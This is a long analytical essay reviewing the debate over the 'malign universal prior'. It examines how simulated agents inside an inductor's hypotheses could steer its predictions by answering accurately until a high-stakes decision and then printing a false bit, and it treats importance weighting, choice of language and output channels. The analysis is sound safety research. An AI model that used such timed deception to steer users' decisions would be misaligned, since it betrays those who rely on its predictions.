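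An invented example shows how much the odds depend on the number of equally important predictions. Suppose the agents' route takes 20 bits before they choose a sequence, and the intended model takes 40. If there are $2^{10}$ equally important predictions, choosing one adds 10 bits, so the agents' total is 30 and the odds are 1,024 to 1 in their favour. If there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, the choice adds 25 bits, so the total is 45 and the odds are 32 to 1 against them. The odds are even at $2^{20}$ predictions, roughly a million.

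Real predictions wouldn't all be equally important, and then a simple count can mislead. What a particular prediction costs the agents is

$$\log_2\frac{\text{total importance of all predictions}}{\text{importance of this one}}.$$

A long list protects the minor entries much better than the major ones. Suppose the list has $2^{25}$ entries, but one decision accounts for 1/1,024 of the total importance. The agents need 10 bits to single it out rather than 25, and they are again 1,024 to 1 ahead on that decision, though they are behind on nearly all the others.

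### Whose importance counts

The agents weight each use of the prior according to their own values rather than the user's. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes a passage from Christiano's essay in which the agents weight uses by something like "their importance to us", where "us" means the simulated civilisation. A use matters to the agents to the extent that changing the prediction would bring about something they want.

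A decision may matter much more or less to the user than to agents in another world who could influence the predictor. Whether an operation will succeed could matter a great deal to the user who asks, even though those agents would gain nothing from the answer. Xu gives an example of the reverse, which he admits is contrived, in which the user asks what program to write and run next. The question might be routine for the user, but agents who controlled the answer could get the user to run programs that serve the agents' values, or even recreate the agents in the user's world.

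Civilisations with different values therefore imitate different versions of $q$, and the log-score result holds for each civilisation only when the average uses its own weights. If we average by what matters to users instead, a civilisation's distribution scores lower than the users' distribution by the divergence between the two. The difference can be large for a single decision. If a decision has a thousandth of the total importance by human standards but a billionth by the agents' standards, the agents need about 30 bits to single it out, instead of the 10 they would need if they used human standards.

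How much the two sets of weights differ depends on what simulated agents tend to want. Resources help with most goals, so many civilisations would probably give high weight to decisions that direct large amounts of resources, while almost none might do so for decisions that matter for narrowly human reasons. Users therefore have some protection in private matters, but little in the large economic decisions that Christiano originally had in mind.

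The agents can influence even low-stakes predictions, because $q$ is a distribution over whole sequences. If a predictor answers a trivial question and later guides an important decision, the question belongs to a sequence the agents want to imitate. They would answer the question correctly to keep their weight for the later decision, so their influence does no harm at that stage, and the user can't detect it from the quality of the predictions. The intended model has its best chance on sequences that never affect anything the agents value, since agents who choose by importance have no reason to write them.

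Xu considers a possible exception in an addendum that he labels highly speculative. Some agents might want to make good predictions even when nothing depends on them. They could still concentrate on the versions of the prior that favour their world, and in the long run they might outperform other programs on unimportant questions too. However, they would not benefit from the importance update. In the invented example, the $2^{10}$ important predictions might be 1 in 1,024 of all predictions. Agents who cared equally about all $2^{20}$ would then need 20 bits for the choice and 40 in total, as many as the intended model, provided that such agents were as common as manipulators.

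Xu is unsure whether the simulated agents' influence would be harmful. He suggests that agents who care about prediction might want to make our universe more predictable, but warns that guesses about simulated agents' preferences are likely to be wrong. An agent that cares only about accuracy has no reason to distort a prediction that nobody acts on. But if people do act on it, several answers might each come true once announced, and the agent could choose the one that makes later events easiest to predict.

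## How the choice of programming language changes the answer

Simulated agents can narrow down their targets by programming language as well as by importance, because inductors that use different languages give the agents' world different weights. How much the agents gain from this depends on how much the languages differ, and on whether one language is a natural choice that everyone would make anyway.

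### A constant that can decide a prediction

Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine $U$ print the string $x$. Let $K_U(V)$ be the length of the shortest emulator, the code that makes $U$ behave like another universal machine $V$. A programmer who knows the shortest program for $x$ on $V$ can print $x$ on $U$ by putting the emulator in front of it, so

$$K_U(x) \le K_U(V) + K_V(x).$$

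By the invariance theorem, a change of machine can lengthen the shortest program by at most a constant, because the same emulator works for every $x$. For the same reason, $U$'s universal prior gives every string at least $2^{-K_U(V)}$ times the probability that $V$'s does.

The constant usually matters little for file compression, because a 1,000-bit emulator adds about 0.01% to the shortest program for an incompressible one-megabyte file. But a 1,000-bit difference in program length changes the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of $2^{1000}$. The change in the odds, measured in bits, can be as large as the combined length of two emulators, because a new machine may lengthen the program for one hypothesis while shortening the program for the other.

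Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. It starts with an ordinary universal computer and a string $s$ of a million coin flips. Given a random program, the ordinary computer prints $s$ with a probability of about $2^{-1,000,000}$. Müller then defines a second computer that prints $s$ if its input is 0 and, if the input starts with a 1, runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is still universal and needs only one extra bit to do anything the ordinary computer can do, but it prints $s$ with a probability above 1/2. A program that makes the ordinary computer emulate the second one must contain $s$, so it is about a million bits long.

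People who used these two computers for prediction would still come to agree, because different universal priors almost surely converge on the same predictions as the data accumulate, as Neth explains. When the data come from a deterministic program, this happens because every program that will ever get a bit wrong makes its first mistake at some finite point. The total weight of the programs that have fitted the data so far but will fail later therefore shrinks towards zero whichever machine we use to measure it, though it may shrink extremely slowly.

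An important prediction may come long before that. Neth illustrates the problem with Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue. On a natural machine, the shortest program might treat all emeralds as green. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the program that treats them all as grue is shorter, so an inductor that uses this machine predicts that the next emerald will be blue.

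Like the grue hypothesis, the agents' program agrees with the intended model up to some point and then disagrees. The inductor's answer at that point depends on the lengths of the two programs, which depend on the universal machine the inductor uses.

Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors when the data come from a deterministic program. This bound doesn't help much here because, as with the original bound, the errors may all fall on important decisions.

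### Why no machine is the natural choice

The agents' task would be different if every civilisation had to arrive at the same machine. Mathematics doesn't seem to provide a reason to.

Suppose we list every hypothesis that a universal prior can contain and give each one a positive weight. The weights must add up to at most 1, and a program must be able to approximate them ever more closely from below, but otherwise we can choose them as we like. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that some universal machine has exactly the resulting mixture as its universal prior. So whatever world the agents live in, some universal machine gives it a weight of one half, though this doesn't mean that anybody uses that machine.

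Neth sees a dilemma in relying on long-run convergence to make the choice of language harmless. Universal priors converge but are not computable, and two of the computable approximations that real users have may never converge.

Neth's proof relies on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that always prints the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or a 0 if both are equally likely. The predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence zero probability. A different approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. For example, a predictor that treats every bit as a coin flip gives zero probability to an endless run of zeros, while another predictor could give it probability one. When two predictors differ on which sequences have zero probability,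 shared evidence may even drive their predictions towards maximal disagreement. Neth shows only that agreement isn't guaranteed, so two sensible approximations might still converge in practice.

Even an ideal agent that acts on its predictions has no such guarantee. Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that applies a universal prior to possible environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for it. They construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives very high weight to environments in which any departure from a chosen policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects at least a little reward from it, so it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards. If the policy predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI does too, which is worse than random guessing. Under another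 of their priors, an agent with a finite lifetime always regards all actions as equally good.

An inductor that only predicts a camera's feed avoids this trap, because it receives the next bit whatever it predicted. But a person who relies on its predictions may still fall into the trap. If the inductor predicts that a course of action would be disastrous and the person avoids it, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

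One possible remedy is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines close to it, meaning that each can emulate the other with a short program. This would exclude Müller's computer with the built-in string. Leike and Hutter object that it just moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. Judging by their figures, the test also seems too weak to exclude machines that give AIXI a dogmatic prior. Suppose such a prior makes AIXI obey its policy whenever the expected reward is above 1/1,024 of the maximum. The machine that produces this prior then needs at most 10 bits to emulate the reference machine. The program that emulates it on the reference machine needs little more than a description of the reference machine, the policy and the threshold, which could all be short.

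Müller had earlier tried to avoid choosing a reference machine, reasoning that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. After reading a bit, a universal computer may behave like a different computer, so feeding in random bits produces a random walk among universal computers. Müller's contrived computer turns into the ordinary one as soon as it reads a 1, but the ordinary one hardly ever turns into the contrived one. If the walk spent a fixed long-run share of its time at each computer, contrived computers would have small shares. Averaging the computers' universal priors, weighted by these shares, would then give a prior that didn't depend on any particular machine.

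The shares don't exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal computers in which the $n$th turns into the next with probability $1-2^{-n}$. A walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has at least a 28 per cent chance of following it for ever, so the long-run share of every computer is zero. Some smaller sets of computers do have the shares he wanted. In one such set, every computer resets to the same fixed computer whenever a certain string turns up in the input, but somebody has to choose the string and the fixed computer.

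Müller thinks the failure has a deeper cause. We can take any machine and rename its outputs by a computable rule, such as one that swaps the million random bits with a million zeros. If we rename the outputs of all machines by the same rule, they relate to each other as they did before, but different strings are simple on each machine. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will leave this ambiguity.

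His argument limits what mathematics can justify, but civilisations might still settle on similar machines out of convenience or habit. Agents who want to influence inductors need to know how often people use each machine, even if no machine is privileged.

### Guessing the language from one's own physics

As in Christiano's story about humanity's future, agents can use their own physics as a clue to the inductor's machine, because short programs on different machines tend to describe different kinds of world. A civilisation whose physical laws are very short in one language and long in most others can therefore guess which inductors give it weight. Christiano's agents use this guess when they choose which sequences to imitate. They weight each sequence by importance and also apply a language update, which weights it by the probability that its user's version of the universal prior gives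 to the agents' own world.

A designer can't remove the clue just by drawing an unusual machine at random. Some worlds will have short programs on that machine too, and the agents it gives weight to are the ones in those worlds.

Even a simple world can require a much longer program in one language than in another. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reports programs for the Game of Life that take 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. If these are close to the shortest possible, the rules take about 720 fewer bits in the shortest case than in the longest. Xu uses the smallest figure because agents can concentrate on the inductors for which their world is simplest.

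To see how much the update saves, let $f_L$ be the fraction of important predictions that people make with language $L$, and let $K_L(w)$ be the cost in bits of the agents' world $w$ in that language. If the agents value all these predictions equally, the share of their attention that goes to users of $U$ is

$$s_U = \frac{f_U\,2^{-K_U(w)}}{\sum_L f_L\,2^{-K_L(w)}}.$$

Without the language update the share would be $f_U$, so the update saves the agents $\log_2(s_U/f_U)$ bits when they single out a user of $U$. Since a share can't exceed 1, the saving is at most $\log_2(1/f_U)$.

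Xu estimates this maximum by treating the agents as if they cared only about universes whose inductors use a machine from a suitable set. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion qualifies, so agents who ignore the rest would save 20 to 30 bits. Xu says he isn't sure of the range, and he doesn't specify how short the description of the agents' world must be on a machine for that machine to belong to the set. Christiano's figure of one civilisation in a million is part of a fictional story, so it doesn't support Xu's estimate.

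The maximum applies only if the agents have good reason to ignore everybody else. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that their world costs 30 bits in $U$ and 50 bits in $V$. Each inductor that uses $U$ then gives their world $2^{20}$ times as much weight, or about a million times. But suppose also that only one civilisation in $2^{20}$ uses $U$, and that almost all the others use $V$. The total weight of the agents' world among the users of $U$ is

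$$2^{-20} \times 2^{-30} = 2^{-50},$$

which is about the same as its total among the users of $V$. The agents have no reason to prefer either group. If one civilisation in $2^{10}$ used $U$, its users would have about a thousand times the total weight of the others, and favouring them would make sense. If only one in $2^{30}$ did, they would have about a thousandth. In general, favouring $U$ pays when

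$$K_V(w) - K_U(w) > \log_2\frac{f_V}{f_U},$$

that is, when the saving in length exceeds the rarity of the language.

The table keeps the rarity of $U$ at one in $2^{20}$ and varies how much shorter the description of the agents' world is in $U$ than in $V$.

| Bits by which the world is shorter in $U$ | Share of attention for users of $U$ | Bits the update saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a million | 0 |
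| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 20 | one half | 19 |
| 30 | 99.9 per cent | 20 |

When a user's language is rarer, the agents can save more bits by concentrating on it, but they also give up more potential targets.

The invariance theorem limits this effect. A programmer can describe the agents' world in $V$ by writing an emulator for $U$ and then adding the world's program in $U$, so the world's shortest description in $U$ can't be more than $K_V(U)$ bits shorter than its shortest description in $V$. In the illustration, that emulator must be at least 20 bits long. If $U$ is so rare that $\log_2(f_V/f_U)$ exceeds $K_V(U)$, no world's inhabitants should favour $U$ on grounds of total weight. A rare language with a short emulator might therefore give its users some protection. But if many civilisations adopt $U$ for reasons unrelated to how easily $V$ can describe it, some agents may have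 good reason to favour it.

The agents' influence also depends on how their weight compares with the intended model's. Suppose the intended model takes 45 bits in both languages and the agents need no bits beyond those that specify their world. They then have almost complete control over each inductor that uses $U$, where they are 15 bits ahead. They are 5 bits behind in each inductor that uses $V$, so they control only about 3 per cent of its prediction. But there are a million times as many inductors that use $V$, so the agents have about 30,000 times as much influence over those in total. Extra weight adds little influence over a predictor that the agents already dominate, so $U$ would have to be considerably more common than the break-even rule suggests before it was worth favouring.

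### Whether the gain is real

In 2020 the forum writer interstice argued that the language update gives the agents no net advantage, then withdrew the objection after Christiano replied. Interstice accepted that the importance update was powerful and, to isolate the effect of language, compared the agents with a direct program, which samples from the important uses of universal priors without simulating any agents. Such a program would probably be hard to write briefly. But Christiano's original argument implied that the agents would beat it even if it existed, because they know which language the inductor uses, information the direct program lacks.

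Let $R$ be the machine on which our universe is simple, and let $U$ be the machine our inductor uses. People in our universe might use many machines for their inductors, so a program that samples from all important uses needs extra bits to single out the users of $U$. Interstice estimated this at roughly $K_R(U)$, the number of bits needed to specify $U$ in terms of $R$. Agents whose world has a short program on $U$ don't need these extra bits, because they can infer from their own physics that they should aim at users of $U$.

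Interstice objected that such agents would need an unusual motive to care about worlds like ours. The argument had assumed that agents want to control worlds that are simple by the same standard as their own. Agents whose world has a short description in $U$ would then want to control other worlds with short descriptions in $U$, but our universe has a short description in $R$. Interstice thought that specifying the unusual motive would take about $K_U(R)$ bits. If describing $U$ in terms of $R$ takes 25 bits and describing $R$ in terms of $U$ also takes 25, the agents gain 25 bits from knowing the language and lose 25 on the motive. Interstice expected the two to cancel on average, which would leave the agents with about as much weight as the direct program.

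Christiano replied that the agents' rivals have to specify our world in the same language. Everything in the inductor is a program for $U$, including the intended model. If the agents care about simplicity as $U$ measures it, they will consider our world in proportion to the weight that $U$ gives it. They will also guess correctly that their target uses $U$. Their probability of picking us is therefore

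$$P_U(\text{our world}) \times P(\text{us} \mid \text{someone who uses } U).$$

A rival that starts from our world and narrows it down to the right predictor has

$$P_U(\text{our world}) \times P(\text{important prediction} \mid \text{our world}) \times P(\text{uses } U \mid \text{important prediction}) \times P(\text{us} \mid \text{someone who uses } U).$$

The factor for our world appears in both products and cancels, leaving the importance update and the language update, which both favour the agents. The intended model doesn't go through these steps one by one, but its directions to the camera must still distinguish that camera from all others, including those whose owners use other languages or make no important predictions.

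An example with invented numbers shows the cancellation. Suppose our world takes 300 bits to describe in $U$, one place in $2^{10}$ makes an important prediction, one important predictor in $2^{20}$ uses $U$, and singling us out among its users takes 15 bits. The agents need 315 bits to pick us, on top of the bits for their own world, output channel and motive. The rival needs 345, and the language accounts for 20 of the 30 extra bits. If our world took 400 bits instead, both totals would rise by 100 and the gap would stay the same. So a designer doesn't gain an advantage over agents of this kind by choosing a language in which our physics is short, because that choice also makes our world easier for them to pick.

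Christiano added that he couldn't see any program whose behaviour would depend on how simple our world is on $R$, the supposedly real measure of simplicity, and that he found the concept slippery. Interstice kept $R$ but reached the same conclusion by another route. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a short program computes an importance function $Q(X, Y)$. It lists all the places where people use $Y$ as their universal machine, weighted by their effect on worlds that are simple on $X$. The important predictions on Earth are then in the list $Q(R, U)$. A direct program has to supply both machines to the function and then find us in the list, which costs

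$$K_U(R) + K_U(U) + K_U(\text{us} \mid Q(R,U)).$$

The agents need $K_U(R)$ bits for the motive, because they have to care about worlds that are simple on $R$. They already know that they should aim at users of $U$, so they pay only

$$K_U(R) + K_U(\text{us} \mid Q(R,U)).$$

The agents save $K_U(U)$ bits, the number needed to describe $U$ in its own language. Interstice explained that the original objection had double-counted the bits the agents need, once for changing what they care about and again for locating our world. Once the agents share our notion of importance, they can use it to find us.

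This seems right but incomplete, because Christiano and interstice measured the saving differently. In Christiano's version, as in Xu's estimate, it depends on how rare $U$ is among important predictors, while in interstice's it depends on the length of a description of $U$. A direct program can use whichever method needs fewer bits. It can sample from all important predictors, which takes more bits the rarer $U$ is, or it can include a description of $U$ and skip the other languages. If one predictor in $2^{20}$ uses $U$ but a description of $U$ takes only 8 bits, the agents' advantage over the direct program is at most about 8 bits.

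That description could be very short. A program that runs on $U$ doesn't need an emulator for $U$, but it normally needs extra code to pass a specification of $U$ to a function such as $Q$. A machine with a built-in instruction that returns its own specification would reduce this extra code to a few bits and still be universal. The direct program would then need almost as few bits as the agents to use the inductor's language. The intended model would gain nothing from the instruction, because it has no importance function to pass the specification to.

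Christiano called his view tentative and said he might be missing something, and neither he nor interstice wrote down a formal model. Both assumed that the agents care about worlds like ours. If only one civilisation in a million cared, specifying agents with that motive would take about 20 more bits, which would cancel the entire saving at the lower end of Xu's range.

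## Whether simulated agents can control what their program prints

Simulated agents who know which inductor to aim at still have to get the right bits into their program's output. Christiano thinks they can find parts of their world that a short output rule might read, and write their message there. Cohen's main objection is that the agents have no way to learn from their world how the output depends on what they do.

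### An output tape that nobody inside can read

Cohen bases his objection on a type of machine with a read-only input tape, several read-write work tapes and a write-only output tape. At each step, the symbols under its reading heads and its internal state determine what it writes, how the heads move and which state comes next. Cohen treats the universal prior as a mixture of all such machines, each given random bits as input. The mixture gives more weight to machines with fewer states and equal weight to machines with the same number of states.

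If one of these machines describes a world, that world is on the work tapes, where nothing the machine prints can affect it. Even if a work tape held an exact copy of the output, the world's inhabitants would have no way of knowing.

Cohen gives an example with ten states, two symbols, two work tapes and an input tape. The machine reads three tapes, so it can be in $10 \times 2^3 = 80$ situations. In each one it prints a 0, prints a 1 or prints nothing, which makes $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about $1.5 \times 10^{38}$. Suppose the agents have worked out everything else about the machine. All the rules are compatible with the world they see, and all have equal weight, so the agents can't do better than spread their belief evenly. Even if they discovered that state 7 organises much of their world, they wouldn't know whether the machine prints anything in that state. Their probability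 of guessing the whole rule correctly would be $3^{-80}$, or about $2^{-127}$, which corresponds to 127 bits.

The rules also come in mirror-image pairs. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally weighted machine that is identical except that it writes a 0 there. Cohen concludes that the agents cannot control which bit is printed, because whatever they do to make one machine print a 1 makes its mirror image print a 0.

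Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a similar point while rebutting a different argument, about AI systems that learn to imitate people. A world model's physics, meaning the rules by which its state evolves, limits what the model can output but never fully determines it, because the output also depends on an output rule that can't be deduced from the physics.

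Cohen also argues that controlling the output would be hard. Agents who plan for the case in which their program has high weight should expect it to be one of the simplest programs that print the same output. If that output came from a simple region of their world, a much simpler program could probably print it too. The output should therefore depend on the most complex features of their society. If only one person in a thousand cared about influencing it, the other 999 probably wouldn't let them reshape those features. Cohen says that the best he could do in the agents' position would be to live in a way that might persuade any watchers that virtue is beneficial.

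This argument works for a region that the agents leave alone. But once they write to a simple region, its contents can be as complicated as a camera's feed while the rule that locates it remains short. A program without the agents could no longer easily print the same bits.

### Aiming at a whole string

Christiano agrees that on Cohen's machine the agents can't make the output more likely to start with a 1. They also can't change the proportion of 1s in a typical output, or any other property that swapping 0s and 1s would reverse. But an inductor's user has already seen some data, and the agents only want to affect what comes next.

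Suppose the data so far are 0100 and the agents want the inductor to predict a 1. They send out 01001 as a sequence of extremely high-energy photons, using one frequency for 0 and another for 1. Some output rules print these bits correctly. Others swap the 0s and 1s and print 10110, which conflicts with the data from the first bit, so the inductor has already dropped them. Rules that garble the message in other ways will almost always conflict with the data too, especially if the data are long. If the rules that print the message correctly have total weight $w$, the agents have added $w$ to the weight behind a 1 and almost nothing to the weight behind a 0.

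Cohen asked what the agents could do if they didn't know the data. They would have to guess the entire sequence, and a wrong guess would drop out of the prediction just as a wrong encoding would. The bits for that guess are counted separately, as part of the agents' choice of a sequence to imitate.

The symmetry leaves the odds between the agents and the intended model unchanged, because it halves the weight of both. Half the relevant rules print the agents' message with the 0s and 1s swapped. Similarly, for every program that prints our camera's data, an equally weighted one prints that data with the 0s and 1s swapped. Each side therefore needs one more bit.

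Cohen also argued from information theory that if the agents know only how probable each output rule is, intelligence can't make their guess more likely to be right than those probabilities allow. He thought sensible agents wouldn't respond to such ignorance by picking a rule at random and acting as though it were true. A gambler choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 doesn't flip a coin to decide which result of the gamble to believe in. Cohen argued that if agents have to act on a wild guess, their program needs extra bits to override their judgement.

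Christiano accepts the limit on guessing, but he doesn't think it helps the intended model. The agents don't have to believe that a channel is the right one in order to use it. If they want influence, they can use whichever channels give them the most, and that will be at least as much as they would get by picking at random. They can also use several channels at once. Let $w(c)$ be the share of their world's programs, by weight, that read channel $c$, and let $C$ be the set of channels to which they write their string. The share that prints it is then

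$$\sum_{c \in C} w(c).$$

This sum may be tiny, but it only has to exceed the share of our world's programs that read one particular camera.

### Comparing the agents' channels with a camera

Christiano illustrates the comparison with made-up figures. He supposes that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of all output rules read a particular camera on Earth, while $2^{-600}$ read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. The agents would then be 400 bits ahead on the output channel. The comparison assumes that the agents' world offers roughly the same range of output rules as ours.

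None of the $3^{80}$ rules in Cohen's example would read a camera, because they only attach a print instruction to steps the machine already takes. For example, a rule might print a 0 whenever the machine updates a cell with three live neighbours. A rule that reads a camera has to add many states to the machine. Cohen accepted that the discussion was about these larger rules, some of which add more states than others.

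Christiano then asks how the comparison would look if physics were the Game of Life. He considers this unrealistic, because our physics is nothing like it and a simple Turing machine would be unlikely to produce it. In such a world, a data file on Earth would be a pattern of magnetisation on a moving hard drive, which would itself be an enormous pattern of cells. To read it, a rule would have to find the drive, follow its movement and convert the magnetisation into bits. Agents who knew the physics could put the same data somewhere much easier to read:

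- They could make many copies, since some rules pick out an interesting structure and read it. If one structure in $2^{60}$ is the file on Earth, such a rule needs about 60 bits to specify it. If the agents put the data in one structure in $2^{10}$ in their own world, 10 bits are enough. (The figures are only illustrative.)
- They could write the data to a single cell, one bit per time step. This would take an incredibly complex engineering project, but a rule that follows one cell is simpler than a rule that reads a scattered set of cells, and much simpler than one that has to recognise a hard drive.
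- They could write near the place where the first live cells were, if the rest of the grid started empty. The weights of all locations can't add up to more than 1, so they must fall towards zero for distant regions, and the initial pattern provides a natural starting point for describing a location.

They could also do all of these at once, and the data would then reach many different output rules.

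*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* mentions other possible channels, such as whether a region contains a certain pattern or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. To be useful, a channel must also be simple. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could control its output by moving iron, but the rule is so complicated that they would gain almost no influence. Because weight falls exponentially as complexity rises, Xu thinks that agents may achieve a large fraction of their possible influence by controlling very small regions of space.

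Christiano mentions two advantages that a camera on Earth might have over the agents' constructions. It exists earlier in history, and less is going on around it, so a rule that searches for interesting structures might find it sooner. He thinks these effects are small, though he calls his conclusion tentative. He challenged Cohen to find a plausible rule for reading a camera that Christiano couldn't answer with a simpler rule for reading bits the agents control. Cohen didn't propose one and argued instead that this was the wrong comparison.

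### Where Cohen changed his mind

While answering Christiano, Cohen found a case in which agents can affect the output. Suppose they want their program to print a particular string of 1,000 bits. They can expect the output to be simple relative to their world. If they write the string somewhere, a rule that copies it from there becomes a fairly simple way to produce output, so the string is more likely to appear. Cohen withdrew his description of the agents as completely ignorant of the output, though he still thought their influence would be extremely limited and imprecise, however intelligent they were.

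He pointed out that simple modifications of the string would become nearly as likely as the string itself. This reduces the agents' weight somewhat, but they can still choose which prediction to favor. If they write the data followed by a 1, most simple modifications, such as reversing the string, produce strings that don't match the data. To work against the agents, a rule would have to copy the data correctly and then change only the last bit, which would normally need extra instructions. Cohen's concession therefore leaves open only how much control the agents have.

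Christiano later suggested that a program could scan many worlds for a beacon, a pattern that civilisations build to send such messages. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits and reduced his central estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25. But he noted that the program would still need a way to turn the beacon's physical form into bits, and a rule for what to do if it found several beacons with different messages.

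Cohen did not accept that the agents win if their channel is simpler than the rule that reads our camera. Agents who write samples from many important data sequences must still happen to choose the sequence from our camera. He thinks the bits for that choice appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, leaving the agents' side with the extra bits needed to control their output.

Cohen and Hutter repeat this argument. They compare three explanations of data from Earth. The first describes how the Earth works and where the data come from. The second samples directly from worlds where predictions are important and exploitable. The third describes intelligent beings who do that sampling and broadcast the result. They argue that specifying where the data come from is equally hard in all three, and that the second explanation is simpler than the third. Intelligence alone wouldn't lead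 the beings to do this, since they would also have to be undeterred by "futility, unverifiability, and expense".

The claim that the bits needed to locate our data cancel is convincing when the simulated agents are compared with a direct program. Both have to select our data from a similar list, but the direct program prints its selection itself, while the agents have to reach an output channel. The agents therefore need an advantage to make up for this, such as their knowledge of the inductor's language. The claim is weaker when the agents are compared with the intended model, which can't use importance to narrow down what it has to specify.

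### Channels that start too early or run too fast

Many simple output rules would start printing when the world begins, long before any agents exist. In the Game of Life, a program might print the state of one cell at every time step from the first. By the time intelligent life evolved, it would have printed a long string that had nothing to do with any camera. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds a similar objection about space. Most of our universe is too far away for humanity ever to affect, because no signal travels faster than light, so perhaps most of the simple places to read from are out of reach.

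The usual reply is that the intended model has the same problem, since it can't start printing until the camera exists. A late start may even be easier to specify for the agents. If no moment is easier to specify than any other, specifying one second of the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang takes about 59 bits. But agents can arrange to be ready at a time with a short description, such as step $10^{100}$. Xu notes that starting at a suitable large number takes little more code than starting at zero.

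A round number also avoids the extra code that Cohen thought a program would need to wait for life, provided that the agents' civilisation lasts long enough. Christiano suggests another way to avoid it, which is for the program to print only under conditions that never occur naturally but that the agents can create. For example, it might record only collisions above a certain energy, which nothing in their universe reaches until somebody builds the right equipment. The program has to specify the threshold, but it doesn't need to recognise life.

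Speed may also be a problem. If a program reads a cell at every time step, agents inside the Game of Life have no time to simulate Earth between one bit and the next. Xu replies that they could run the simulation first, store the results and broadcast them later. Christiano similarly expects them to do the calculation once and send the results along many channels. They might still be unable to build a machine that sets a cell to an arbitrary value at every step, just as the speed of light may rule out some kinds of control in our universe. They would then use the simplest channel they could control. If they could change the cell only every thousand steps, they would need a rule that reads it at that interval, which would take a few more bits to specify.

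Advance calculation works well for predicting a camera's feed, but it is less clear that it works when the predictor also receives inputs, such as the actions of a robot whose observations it predicts. The predictor's programs then also need an input rule, which determines how each action enters the world they describe. The agents would have to detect each action and respond to it, so they couldn't prepare a single recording in advance. Christiano believes his argument still works in this case, though he says this isn't obvious and he has thought about it less.

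X4vier granted that strange input and output rules are as much of a problem for the intended model as for the agents. But nearly all the complexity of the intended model is in those rules, so agents whose rules were just as complex would gain very little by living in a simpler world. Christiano therefore had to explain why the agents' rules should be shorter. He replied that agents can look for the least awkward channel, and that the anthropic update also helps them. X4vier eventually agreed.

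### Whether a false prediction would be suicide

Even if the agents can control a suitable channel, Cohen doubts that they would ever print a false bit. His survival argument applies if people outside are running the program and will stop it at its first mistake. He expects far more agents to favour letting their world continue than ending the simulation in the hope of improving somebody else's world. They would also have to make the mistake at exactly the right moment without being able to see what their program has printed.

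Timing is less of a problem if the agents write a whole string. They place the false bit in the data after the record of everything that leads up to the important decision. They don't need to know when the program will print it or when the inductor's user will reach that point.

In Christiano's scenario nobody is running the program, so a false bit reduces the agents' weight in future predictions but doesn't end their world. It eliminates only the programs that read the channel where they wrote it. Christiano expects the agents to use channels that begin after a long delay or after a certain pattern appears, and that fail only on the prediction they want to influence. The inductor will drop those programs afterwards, but its user may already have acted on the prediction.

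If somebody is running the programs, Cohen's argument gives the agents a good reason not to deviate, unless they care more about the outside world than about their own continued existence. Some civilisations might, and others might deviate because they don't believe anyone is running them. Cohen guesses that one in 32 of the civilisations that try to influence their output would be willing to deviate, which adds only 5 bits to the agents' disadvantage.

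## Whether to aim at one predictor or many

A program prints only one sequence, so it can't match more than one inductor's data. Simulated agents can write different sequences to different output channels, or pick a target at random, but they still have a fixed total weight to divide among the inductors they hope to influence. They must decide whether to give it all to the most promising inductor or spread it among several.

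### Dividing a fixed total

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from the debate itself. Suppose that if the agents put all their effort into inductor $i$, their programs would have $k_i$ times the weight of the intended model. If they give it only a share $r_i$ of their effort, the odds in their favour are $k_i r_i$ to 1, and they control a fraction

$$\frac{k_i r_i}{1+k_i r_i}$$

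of its prediction. The shares add up to 1. If $v_i$ is the importance of inductor $i$ by the agents' own standards, they want to make the sum

$$\sum_i v_i\,\frac{k_i r_i}{1+k_i r_i}$$

as large as possible. The odds $k_i$ depend partly on how simple the agents' world is in that inductor's language.

A little more effort on inductor $i$ brings a return of

$$\frac{v_i k_i}{(1+k_i r_i)^2}$$

per unit. The return starts at $v_i k_i$ and shrinks as the agents' control grows. So they should keep moving effort to wherever the return is highest until the returns are equal, and ignore any inductor whose return is lower than that from the start.

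The table gives the best division between two equally important inductors.

| Odds with all effort on the first | Odds with all effort on the second | Best division of effort | Control of each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 and 50 per cent | 99.8 and 99.8 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 and 0 per cent | 9.1 and 0 per cent |
| 1,000 | 500 | 41 and 59 per cent | 99.8 and 99.7 per cent |

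Suppose the agents would have odds of 1,000 to 1 of controlling either inductor if they put all their effort into it. An even split would give them 99.8 per cent control of each, while concentrating on one would raise that to only 99.9 per cent and lose the other entirely. If the odds are instead 0.1 and 0.05, an even split would give them 4.8 per cent control of one prediction and 2.4 per cent of the other, less in total than the 9.1 per cent they get by concentrating on the easier target. If the odds are 1,000 and 500, the agents do best by putting more effort into the harder target, because they need twice as much effort there to reach the same odds, though an even split does almost as well.

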